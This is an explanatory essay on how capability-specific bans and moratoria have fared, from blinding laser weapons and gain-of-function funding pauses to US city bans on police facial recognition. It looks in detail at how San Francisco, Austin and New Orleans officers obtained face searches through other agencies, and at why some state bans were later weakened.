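# What bans and moratoria on specific technological capabilities have achieved, and what they imply for AI

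## What is a capability-specific ban, and how can anyone tell whether it worked?

A capability-specific ban forbids one thing a technology can do, or one use of it, and leaves the rest of the technology legal. More than a hundred states have agreed not to use laser weapons designed to blind people, but their armies still use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Police in San Francisco may run a suspect's fingerprints through a database but may not do the same with a photograph of the suspect's face. Such bans date back to at least 1868, when a group of states gave up exploding bullets but kept ordinary ones.

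AI has renewed interest in capability-specific bans. It has so many uses that a law against all of it is hard to picture, so people who worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) often ask governments to forbid particular capabilities instead. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a rule of "no AI" for armies would be like states in the late 19th century deciding to have "no industrialization". States of that era did try to restrict particular industrial products, including poison gas, submarines and exploding bullets, and some of the attempts worked.

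Several other kinds of rule resemble a capability-specific ban. One is a licensing scheme, which allows an activity to anyone who gets approval first. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance contains both a licensing scheme and a ban. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reports that city departments must set a policy and win approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, for surveillance technology they use or want to buy. The ordinance bans departments from using facial recognition and gives them no way to apply for approval.

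A voluntary norm is an expectation that a group holds its members to without legal penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union never signed an agreement on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave buildings largely standing, yet both held back from an arms race in them. In 2022 the United States announced that it would stop destructive missile tests against satellites and that it hoped to make this an international norm.

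A ban in the strict sense has no end date. A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary, ending on a set date or when stated conditions are met. People use the two words loosely. In the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*, the Berkeley law professor Catherine Crump calls the 2019 city measures a moratorium, while Frank Noto, president of the community group Stop Crime SF, complains that San Francisco should have passed a moratorium instead of a ban. Noto's usage is more exact, because the San Francisco rule lasts until the city changes it. He objected that an open-ended rule discourages people from developing uses he would welcome, such as finding a kidnap victim or a person with dementia who has wandered from home. A funding pause is weaker than a ban or a moratorium, because the government stops paying for an activity but leaves it legal for anyone who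 can find other funding.

### Four bans, and the point at which each applies

A rule can restrict a technology at any of several stages: research funding, development, possession, transfer, or use. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that armies might have found it easier to refrain from gas attacks and the bombing of cities if they had not already had the weapons when their wars began. But a rule that applies early also restricts more harmless work, and enforcing it requires inspecting laboratories and factories.

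The US government has restricted gain-of-function research by pausing federal funding for it. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, and the disputed ones make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In October 2014, the White House science office paused federal funding for selected experiments of this disputed kind on influenza viruses and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS while officials weighed the risks and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The pause bound federal agencies and the laboratories they funded. In May 2025, an executive order imposed a broader pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place, and ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern". Neither measure outlawed the research itself.

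The moratorium on heritable human genome editing applies to development, at the step where a laboratory technique would become a medical procedure. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that are used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Many countries let scientists edit embryos in a dish. The moratorium consists of public statements and national laws. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, and in 2019 a group of scientists called for a formal global moratorium. Neither statement is legally binding, but dozens of countries have statutes that bind clinics and researchers on their territory.

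City bans on facial recognition cover possession as well as use. San Francisco's supervisors passed the first in the United States on 14 May 2019, by eight votes to one, and Oakland in California and Somerville in Massachusetts did the same that year. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, no city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology. The rule binds almost no one else. Private companies may still use it, as MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out at the time, and the code exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. A city also has no authority over the FBI, whose identification system held about 411 million photographs when Fortune (2019) reported the vote.

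The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids its parties to use in war, or transfer to anyone else, laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it lets them build and keep such weapons. States adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995 as an addition to an older convention on inhumane weapons, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. It binds only its parties, of which the United Nations treaty record lists 109. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that ten states at the conference wanted to forbid production too. Four objected that a production ban would require verification measures and that the conference had no time to negotiate them.

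### Compliance, circumvention and durability

Whether a ban "worked" can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately.

Compliance means that those bound by a rule follow it. The evidence comes from purchase orders, search logs, court filings, grant records and inspections of weapons stocks. Interpreting it requires understanding the rule's scope definition, the wording that decides which acts, actors and tools the rule covers. A soldier blinded by a laser is not proof that anyone broke the Vienna protocol, because the treaty exempts blindness that is a side effect of a legitimate laser system. An investigator would have to show that the makers designed the weapon to blind, or that an army neglected the precautions the treaty also requires. Similarly, a shop that runs a face search in San Francisco does not breach the city's rule, which doesn't cover shops, even if the search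 resembles the uses the supervisors objected to.

Circumvention means reaching the forbidden result by a route that the rule does not cover or its enforcers cannot detect. For example, in 1899 states at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but did not ban gas in canisters. Scharre and Lamberth note that Germany exploited that gap early in the First World War. Evidence of circumvention is the forbidden result appearing through an organisation the rule does not bind, in a country that never signed, under an exemption (a written exception to the rule), or with a different tool.

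A different tool is harder to judge, because a substitute, meaning a permitted technology that meets most of the need the banned one would have met, can be either a loophole or the reason a ban succeeds. It counts as circumvention only if it brings back the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The law professor Frank Pasquale warned in the ABA Journal that other kinds of recognition could replace facial recognition, and mentioned pavement that tracks people by their gait and a military laser that identifies them by their heartbeat. If a ban on facial recognition was meant to stop the authorities from following people around a city, gait-reading pavement defeats it. A dazzler, a laser meant to overwhelm a person's sight temporarily without lasting injury, also does much of what a blinding laser would do for an army. But a soldier who recovers in a few minutes has been spared the permanent blindness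 that the drafters in Vienna wanted to prevent.

Durability is whether a rule stays in force and keeps its strength as politics and technology change. The evidence is a dated list of amendments, new exemptions, repeals and withdrawals, and a record of what happened when somebody powerful began to want what the rule forbids. Some agreements restrain states for a while and then collapse. The US–Soviet treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles lasted from 1972 until the United States left it in 2002, and the naval limits that the great powers agreed in the 1920s held back an arms race for 14 years. But a moratorium that ends because its conditions have been met has served its purpose. A rule's long life is also weak evidence of durability if nobody has had a reason to break it.

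### What would have happened anyway

That last difficulty is the counterfactual problem, which is working out what would have happened without the ban. A 1980 protocol bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, according to a summary of the convention by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. A bullet that leaves shards of glass in the body is one example. Scharre and Lamberth report that militaries have not developed such weapons, so compliance looks excellent. But they also observe that undetectable shards would not make a bullet any better at stopping a soldier. Militaries might therefore have avoided these weapons even without the ban. Scharre and Lamberth claim at most that the ban turned a vague general duty to avoid unnecessary suffering into a clear rule.

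*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, which is a match between behaviour and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the degree to which the rule changes behaviour in the desired direction. States can comply fully with a rule that has little or no effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, and compliance was nearly perfect on paper. After the Soviet Union fell, its successor states met many of their environmental commitments because their factories had closed. Conversely, a demanding rule that many people break may still change behaviour more than an easy one that everybody keeps.

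There is reason to expect many treaty rules to be easy to keep, because states choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and who concluded that breaches come mostly from ambiguous wording, weak administration and events outside a government's control. The paper compares states choosing treaties to school orchestras choosing music. A school board member counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

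She should have measured difficulty. Downs and colleagues call this depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree on equal cuts. Either could gain for a time by keeping its own tariffs up while the other lowers them, but it is deterred by the threat that the other will retaliate with high tariffs for some number of periods. The deal holds only if the losses during the retaliation, discounted by 5 percent for each further period, are at least as large as the gain from cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal. A cut of 5 percent needs a threat of just two periods of retaliation, but even a threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper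 than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues concede that their model does not prove the rival scholars wrong. It shows only that compliance figures could mislead. They also list some deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War that had no enforcement provisions, but they doubt that these are fair counterexamples, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was disappearing. Still, anyone who cites a high compliance rate as evidence of success now needs an estimate of the agreement's depth, because the rate means little without one.

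Lacking a better method, Downs and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without an agreement from conditions when it was signed or the trend in the years before. For a weapon or an experiment, this means asking whether anybody had it or was about to. The evidence of this is stronger for blinding lasers than for glass bullets. Doswald-Beck reports that in the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser with a sales leaflet promising that it would injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and that a rifle-mounted American system, able to blind permanently at up to a kilometre, was due to be manufactured that year. This shows that there were weapons for the treaty to stop, though not that the treaty was what stopped them. It can also help to compare people bound by the rule with those who are not, such as people in a neighbouring city, a state outside the treaty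 or a privately funded laboratory.

### Hidden violations and famous bans

Any count of violations includes only those that somebody noticed. Evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its whaling catch data and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin. Japan seriously violated the naval limits of the 1920s, often in secret, and a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite found that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced.

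If inspectors could miss that in a cruiser, they could more easily miss something smaller, and the easier a banned activity is to hide, the less a clean record proves. A database search usually leaves a log, but a child born from an edited embryo looks like any other child. For pathogen research, the Congressional Research Service notes that some US oversight applies only to federally funded work, and cites an estimate that about a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A lack of reports from private labs is therefore poor evidence that they aren't doing the restricted work.

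The bans that people remember are also an unrepresentative sample of all bans. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it is, because people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties but tend to forget technologies that nobody built. For instance, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The motives for restraint are hard to establish afterwards, and restraint can occur without any ban. By Maas's account, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

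The bias that Maas describes makes bans look less successful than they are. The one that Downs and colleagues describe makes them look more successful, because states mostly don't write treaties they expect to break, so those treaties are never recorded as failures. Nobody knows how large either bias is, and there is no reason to suppose that they cancel out. Facial recognition, edited embryos, blinding lasers and engineered viruses all drew heavy publicity, which is why the records are good enough to study. That publicity also means that the share of these four bans that held cannot serve as the odds for the next one.

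## Have city bans on facial recognition stopped the police from using it?

City bans have mostly stopped police departments from running their own facial recognition systems, but officers have still obtained results from systems run by others. Detectives in San Francisco and Austin emailed photographs of suspects to agencies the bans didn't cover and asked them to run searches. Officers in New Orleans received alerts from a private camera network. Few requests have been documented in San Francisco and Austin, though nobody has been able to count them reliably.

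### How police look for a face

Police mostly use facial recognition to identify people in photographs. An investigator takes a still from a security camera or a witness's phone, known as a probe image, and uploads it to a search program. The program measures the face, compares it with every face in a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. The database may hold mugshots, driving licence photographs or pictures copied from the web. MacMillan (2024), who reviewed police documents for the Washington Post, reports that the list can include dozens of faces and that a person has to choose among them. A blurred probe image or a careless choice can lead police to the wrong person. Police and prosecutors call the result an investigative lead and do not present it in court as proof.

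Live recognition starts from a list of people instead of a crime scene photograph. Cameras scan everyone who walks past, software compares each face with the list, and officers get an alert when it finds a likely match. The European Union restricts police use of live recognition more tightly than searches of stored images, while San Francisco's ban treats the two alike.

### What San Francisco's ordinance forbids

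The ban is a single subsection of a long ordinance on surveillance technology, which took effect on 15 July 2019. As first enacted in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), it covers any "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. City departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology. On the ordinary meaning of those words, a department obtains it by accepting a free trial and retains it by keeping an old system, and an officer accesses it by logging in to another agency's system.

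The same verbs apply to "any information obtained from" facial recognition. Without that clause, a department could legally have someone else run the software and send it the name. The ordinance excuses a department that receives such information by accident, as long as it did not ask for the information and logs the event in its annual surveillance report.

Departments may use other surveillance tools in an emergency without prior approval. But the facial recognition ban opens with "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", so it appears to hold in emergencies too.

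The ordinance is more generous about who must obey it. It exempts the airport and port facilities, and it lets the district attorney and the sheriff exempt themselves by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology for investigations or prosecutions and that the ordinance's rules would obstruct that work. California law treats both as county offices and stops cities from interfering with their investigations. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, an October 2025 audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that the district attorney had 26 exempt surveillance technologies and the sheriff had 22. Its examples for both offices include facial recognition software, which the city's police department cannot lawfully have.

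Enforcement depends mainly on lawsuits. A person affected by a violation may sue the city, but must first send written notice and give the city 30 days to correct the problem. If the city corrects it, the person has no grounds to sue. Otherwise, a court can order the city to comply and must award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins. The ordinance provides for neither fines nor damages, and its current text omits a draft clause that made knowing misuse of surveillance equipment a misdemeanour.

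This procedure might work well against a banned system that stays on a police server for years, but it works badly against a single search, which is over before anyone outside the department hears of it. The city could respond to a complaint by retraining the officer and then declare the matter corrected.

The auditors also found that no city body monitors whether departments comply, that departments investigate complaints against themselves, and that the city committee administering the ordinance had assigned one full-time employee to the work. San Jose, a nearby city with its own privacy rules, had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team.

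That is why the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers private lawsuits so important. It argues that officials rarely have the resources to monitor other officials and often don't want to report their peers, and that residents need paid lawyers to hold officials to the rules themselves. Supervisor Matt Dorsey, who proposed in 2025 to limit such suits, calls them "baseless but costly".

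### City phones and police mugshots

The ordinance's definition covers verifying a person as well as identifying one, so it also covered phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face, a feature unrelated to policing. Under the June 2019 wording, a department broke the law if it bought such phones for its staff or kept the ones it had, even if everybody typed in a passcode. The supervisors had exempted ordinary phones from the general rules on surveillance technology, but not from the facial recognition ban. Later that year, the Berkeley City Council (2019) considered a ban with an explicit exception for personal communication devices.

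In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to fix the problem. A department may now possess a device with facial recognition if the manufacturer built the feature in, the department cannot delete it, the device's other functions are necessary for essential city work, and nobody bought it for the facial recognition. The department must also leave the feature unused, so city employees may not unlock the phone with their faces. Before buying a new device of this kind, the department and the city's purchasing office must confirm in writing that the conditions apply and that no version without the feature is available. Departments that hold such devices must certify their compliance every year.

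The amendment was sensible, but it made compliance with the ban harder to check. In June 2019, finding the software on a city device was enough to prove a violation. Now an inspector also has to show that somebody bought the device for that purpose or switched the feature on. The Controller's auditors note that departments may buy any technology with facial recognition, not just phones, as long as they do not use that function, and more kinds of equipment are likely to come with it built in.

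The ordinance's ban on retaining facial recognition mattered more to the San Francisco Police Department than the phones did. The department had a system that could search its mugshots by face, and staff shut it down because of the ban. This is the clearest sign that the ordinance changed something, since the police gave up a tool they already had. The department's inventory of surveillance technology still includes a photo management system from DataWorksPlus, a company that also sells face search software. The inventory lists only product names, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether any face search function remains installed.

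### Asking another agency to run the search

In February 2023 the San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the supervisors about searches two of its officers had requested. In May 2020 one officer sent photographs from two robberies and an assault to an analyst at a fusion centre, an office where law enforcement agencies pool information. In June 2021 the other sent footage of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and then to the police in Daly City, just south of San Francisco. The department counts four requests, while MacMillan counts at least five, apparently because one request contained photographs from two crimes.

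No search returned a match. In the stabbing case, the officer had also circulated the suspect's picture to colleagues, and one of them recognised him. Police arrested the man, and the district attorney charged him.

The first officer had some excuse, because the department held no training on the ordinance until September 2020, 14 months after it took effect and four months after those first requests. The second officer had less excuse, because in January 2021, five months before the stabbing requests, the department had sent every member a bulletin stating that it was unlawful to get facial recognition information from "city or non-city entities" unless narrow exceptions applied.

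It is unclear whether the ordinance forbids these requests. The December 2019 amendment, written with phones in mind, limited the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and added the same phrase to the clause on information. Read literally, the San Francisco Administrative Code might therefore not cover a search that Daly City runs on its own computers. The code also does not list "request" among the acts it prohibits, and an officer who asks for a search and gets no match has arguably not obtained any information. Berkeley's ordinance avoids this problem by making it a violation to "request" the technology or its results.

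But a literal reading fits poorly with the rest of the ordinance. The exception for accidental receipt protects a department only if it "does not request or solicit" the information, and that exception would hardly be needed if information from outside were always allowed. The police have not tried to rely on the literal reading, which they rejected in their bulletin. Department spokesman Evan Sernoffsky told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them.

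No one is publicly known to have been punished. The department's internal affairs division investigated the first officer's requests, and the city's Department of Police Accountability investigated the second officer's. Sernoffsky declined to say whether either investigation led to discipline, calling it a personnel matter. MacMillan reports that the city imposed no consequences on the department.

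Austin's officers used the same method more often and got more results from it. The city council had banned facial recognition in June 2020, a month after the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. The resolution prohibits city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent threat or danger and with the city manager's approval.

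Austin police then learned that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had a contract with Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of images taken from social media and other websites. MacMillan found that Leander police sent Austin officers the results of at least 13 searches. Austin officers explicitly requested at least six of these between May 2022 and January 2024. It is unclear from the records whether anyone requested at least seven others. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name around. In December 2022 an Austin detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him as someone who could do facial recognition.

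Some of the searches appeared to produce hits. "That's him! Thank you very much," one Austin officer replied to a set of photographs. Prosecutors later charged the man in the photographs with aggravated assault for allegedly rushing at someone with a knife. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in the armed robbery of a shop. He told MacMillan he was innocent, but prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had appeared in an online video in the same clothes. Both men were awaiting trial when MacMillan's report came out in May 2024. The city's police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor city officials had authorised the searches, and that the department had begun reviewing possible violations.

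Austin's resolution has no phrase like San Francisco's about city-issued devices, so its wording cannot explain what happened in Austin. Officers used results that the resolution plainly prohibited them from using, outside the emergency procedure, and the city learned of it when a newspaper obtained their emails.

Clearview's own rules did not prevent it either. The company forbids police customers from sharing their access with other agencies, but its software let them export results. In 2023 its chief executive told customers that Clearview would restrict exports, but the Leander officer appears to have kept sending results by pasting images into emails.

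### Leads that nobody asked for

Police may receive a lead from a face search without asking for one. In September 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that the city's police had charged a man with illegally firing a gun after a face search identified him. The lead came from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the Bay Area's fusion centre. Police said they had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. The centre's director, Mike Sena, told MacMillan that his analysts pass on a lead whenever they find a match, and that they would not withhold one about a murder suspect.

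San Francisco's ordinance permits this as long as the police did not ask for the information and they log that they received it. The department's February 2023 report to the supervisors covers only the searches that officers requested and does not include the gun case.

Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that police routinely exploited this exception. By his account, they sent "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' photographs to other agencies in the region, which might run the pictures through their own software and send back a name. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The documents MacMillan describes do not settle the dispute, but circulating photographs can prompt such searches. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI published photographs of rioters and asked for help naming them, and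 The Markup (2021) reports that Miami police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview. A flier sent around the Bay Area could have the same effect without containing a request that anyone could call illegal.

State and federal agencies offer the same service on a more permanent basis. Before Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess warned colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and had "no control over it whatsoever". He called the bill window dressing. Pittsburgh police say they do not use the technology. A 2016 Georgetown Law study cited by Fortune found that about half of Americans were in a face recognition database that law enforcement could search, and city councils cannot remove their residents from such databases.

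### Private cameras and free trials

New Orleans went further than any of these cities, and its police did not need another agency. The city council banned police facial recognition in 2020. Such a rule was hard to enforce there. In October 2021, The Lens' local report *Neighborhoods Watched* described the city's surveillance as a changing patchwork of tools maintained by city departments, semi-independent agencies and private nonprofits. In 2022 the council relaxed the ban so that police could use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes.

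One of the nonprofits, Project NOLA, later ran live facial recognition on its own camera network. The Marshall Project (2025), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that when the network detected someone on a wanted list, officers who had downloaded the group's app were notified of the person's location. The council had relaxed its ban to help detectives investigate particular crimes, but officers were now getting alerts from continuous surveillance of public streets. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, objected that the usual guardrails on police and prosecutors disappear when a private organisation runs the surveillance. Shortly before the Post published its investigation, the police department said it would suspend its use of the technology. The private cameras remained, and in August 2026 Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than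 You Know* still described New Orleans as a city whose facial recognition cameras watch everyone.

San Francisco's police also use private cameras, but their policy bars them from using facial recognition "in connection with" those cameras or the data from them (San Francisco Police Department, 2022).

Portland, Oregon, goes further and restricts private owners. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities* records an addition to the city code that bans private use in places of public accommodation, which include shops, restaurants and hotels. This restricts the route used in New Orleans, since a business that may not run the software has no matches to pass on to the police. The rule would clearly stop a bar from scanning its customers, but it may not stop a nonprofit from scanning a public street. It also does nothing about Clearview, whose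 images come from the web, or about police in the next town.

Police use of facial recognition is hardest to detect when officers use free trial accounts, which leave no contract, invoice or budget request for auditors and journalists to check, as they normally would. Clearview won many of its early police users by giving individual officers free trials, and BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that employees of nearly 2,000 public agencies had used its software, in many cases without their superiors' knowledge. San Francisco's ban formally covers these trials, because an officer who opens a free account has obtained and used the technology.

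### How many searches did the bans prevent?

The evidence that the bans worked is that few searches have come to light. San Francisco's police shut down their mugshot search and report only a handful of requests since. In Austin, a city of nearly a million people, officers are known to have received 13 results. An officer with a licence can search whenever a case has a photograph, but an Austin detective had to hear of the right person in Leander, write to him and hope for a reply. That inconvenience must have prevented some searches. The bans also kept facial recognition out of routine police work, since no chief could set up a unit for it or train officers to use it.

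Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* describes a separate Washington Post investigation, in which police departments in 15 states provided records of facial recognition use in more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Those records do not give a rate of use applicable to San Francisco or Austin, so any estimate of how many searches the bans prevented is still a guess.

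The known violations are also a minimum. San Francisco's were disclosed in the police department's own report, and Austin's were found through public records requests and confidential sources. Neither method would catch a search requested by phone. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports even where it is legal, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. San Francisco's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had broken state and local law by failing to respond adequately to EFF's request for documents about face recognition and the regional fusion centre.

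Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco in July 2024. It alleges that police violated the ban many times through neighbouring agencies and left several instances out of their annual reports, according to the local radio station KALW (2024). Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the nonprofit's director, Brian Hofer, who helped to draft the ordinance, says the police ignored every letter giving them 30 days to correct a violation. Sernoffsky has denied that the department routinely evaded the ban beyond the cases it made public.

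The bans probably cut police use of facial recognition by a lot, mainly by keeping it from becoming routine. They did much less to stop an officer investigating a serious crime who had a photograph and could ask a friend in another department to run the search. Their effect also depends on officers not having easy access to the software. In New Orleans, where an app gave officers that access, the remaining restrictions seem to have had little effect until reporters started asking about them.

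### Unsolved crimes and the case for the bans

Police and their allies argue that every search a ban prevents could leave a crime unsolved. A robbery often leaves police with a clear picture of a stranger but no name, and the San Francisco and Austin officers broke the rules in cases like this. When San Francisco passed its ban, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that facial recognition would make it cheaper and faster to find suspects and missing people, as Biometric Update reported at the time. Supporters of the New Orleans network say it contributed to a pronounced drop in crime.

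The New Orleans claim is weak evidence on its own, because violent crime fell in most large American cities in the same years. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues ran a better test in a 2024 paper in the journal *Cities*, which followed 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020. Police departments adopted facial recognition in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in violence over the same period in cities that had adopted it and cities that had not. They found that homicide and other serious violence fell in the adopting cities relative to the rest, with no sign of wider racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had linked the technology to wider racial disparities in arrests.

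The 2024 result deserves some weight, but cities do not adopt facial recognition at random. A department that buys it may well buy cameras and hire analysts at about the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The data also end soon after the first bans began, so the study measures what happens when police gain the technology. It provides little evidence about what a city loses by giving it up, particularly if its officers can still occasionally ask a neighbouring police force to run a search.

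Civil liberties groups reply in part that the technology leads police to suspect the wrong people. MacMillan counts at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, who say in lawsuits that facial recognition played a role in their wrongful arrests, and a 2019 federal study found the tools less accurate for people of colour. Secrecy makes the errors harder to correct, because a defendant who never learns of the search cannot challenge it. The bans may have encouraged this secrecy. An Austin detective who gets a name from Leander has a strong reason to leave the search out of the case file, and Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on information police had obtained in violation of the ban.

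Better software and a duty to disclose searches would answer much of that complaint, but not the other reason San Francisco's supervisors gave in the ordinance, that facial recognition would "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". For anyone who holds that view, a more accurate system is a greater threat, however many robberies it helps solve. But the argument applies much more strongly to the New Orleans cameras, which scanned everyone on the street for wanted people, than to a detective with one photograph of a man holding a knife. A city that cared mainly about constant monitoring could ban live recognition and allow searches for suspects in serious crimes under a judge's supervision. It would then have to do what New Orleans failed to do and keep the permitted searches from expanding into live recognition.

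## Why have some facial recognition bans been weakened while others lasted?

Most city bans on facial recognition appear to still be in force, but states have been quicker to change their rules. Virginia replaced its ban after a year, California let a moratorium lapse, and Vermont added an exception. Rising crime contributed to some of these changes, but crime also rose in cities that kept their bans. How easily opponents could change each rule seems to have mattered at least as much.

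### How many bans remain

Probably about 20 American cities and counties have a ban in force in late 2026. This estimate is based on older figures because nobody seems to publish a running count. In 2022, EFF listed 17 communities that had banned government use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 city bans on police use by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. In May 2024, Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* cited a Security Industry Association tally of 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont. The association represents companies that sell security equipment.

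The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), updated in December 2025, gives the latest dated count of laws specifically about the technology, with 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states having them. If the list is complete, there were at most 23 local bans at that point, and presumably fewer, because some of the laws only set conditions on the technology's use. The wave of bans that began in San Francisco had largely ended by 2022, but no wave of city repeals followed.

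### The rules that changed

In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a state statute expressly allowed it. In 2022 it passed such a statute. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) linked this and similar moves elsewhere to a surge in crime and more lobbying by the software's developers. New Orleans, which was about to relax its own ban, had 67 percent more homicides over two years than over the previous two.

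Under the new Virginia law, the software must score at least 98 percent in a federal accuracy test, and police may not use it to track people in real time. Even so, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the law as mainly subjective guidelines that allow broad police use. The wording of the 2021 ban made the reversal easier because it allowed for a later law authorising the police to use the technology. Legislators who wanted that law could present it as the next step in the same policy.

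Vermont's legislature used similar wording in 2020, when it barred police from using facial recognition until a later law allowed it. The next year it allowed one use, in investigations of the sexual exploitation of children. Few legislators would want to vote against that exception, and it leaves the rest of the ban unchanged. The 2024 tally still counted Vermont as a state with a ban.

California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect in January 2020 and expired in January 2023 without a vote to end it. It did not cover other police uses of the technology. LexisNexis' *Tech Week* (2022) reported in May 2022 that an effort to make the moratorium permanent was meeting resistance, at a time when crime was rising and research showed that the software had become more accurate across skin tones.

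The moratorium's supporters then split. According to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*, Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had co-sponsored the moratorium, proposed a bill to let police use facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), his former ally, backed a rival bill to ban it in body cameras through 2034. Neither bill became law. Because the moratorium had already expired, face-scanning body cameras remained legal, whereas a permanent ban would have stayed in force.

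San Francisco's voters loosened the city's surveillance rules in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, a package of police powers. Mayor London Breed had put it on the ballot while seeking re-election amid anger about crime. The police previously needed the supervisors' approval before using a new surveillance tool. Now they can use one for up to a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors, and can keep using it unless the supervisors reject that policy. The measure also makes it easier for the police to fly drones and install public cameras.

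The facial recognition ban itself stayed in the city's code. But officers may now have used a new camera system for months before the supervisors learn what it can do, which makes it harder for the supervisors to notice a system that includes face search.

### Crime also rose where bans survived

Oakland, Minneapolis and Jackson, Mississippi, adopted bans between 2019 and 2021 and appear not to have weakened them since, even though killings rose steeply in all three cities in 2020 and 2021. Jackson's councillors adopted its ban in 2020 over concerns about privacy and racial discrimination. The city's murder rate became one of the highest in the country. If crime alone were enough to undo a ban, Jackson's should have been among the first undone, but Biometric Update still described it as in force in 2024.

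These three bans had no expiry date, so opponents who wanted to end them had to persuade a majority of the council to reopen the question. California's moratorium had an expiry date, so its supporters needed a majority to extend it.

The bans' local scope probably also mattered. A city council that bans facial recognition answers to the voters who wanted the ban, while a state legislature also answers to suburbs and rural counties that may not have wanted one. City bans also restrict the police less, because an officer can sometimes ask a neighboring town to run a search. Some city bans may have lasted partly because they are easy to get around in this way. Virginia's statewide ban covered neighboring towns too, which gave police chiefs more reason to fight it.

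It is less clear whether strong enforcement provisions help bans last. EFF praises Oakland for letting anyone sue over a violation and for providing damages to people the city subjected to facial recognition. It also praises Minneapolis for making evidence obtained in breach of its ban inadmissible. These provisions should improve compliance, but they also give a city a reason to amend the rule. In San Francisco, for example, Matt Dorsey's 2025 proposal was aimed at residents' lawsuits.

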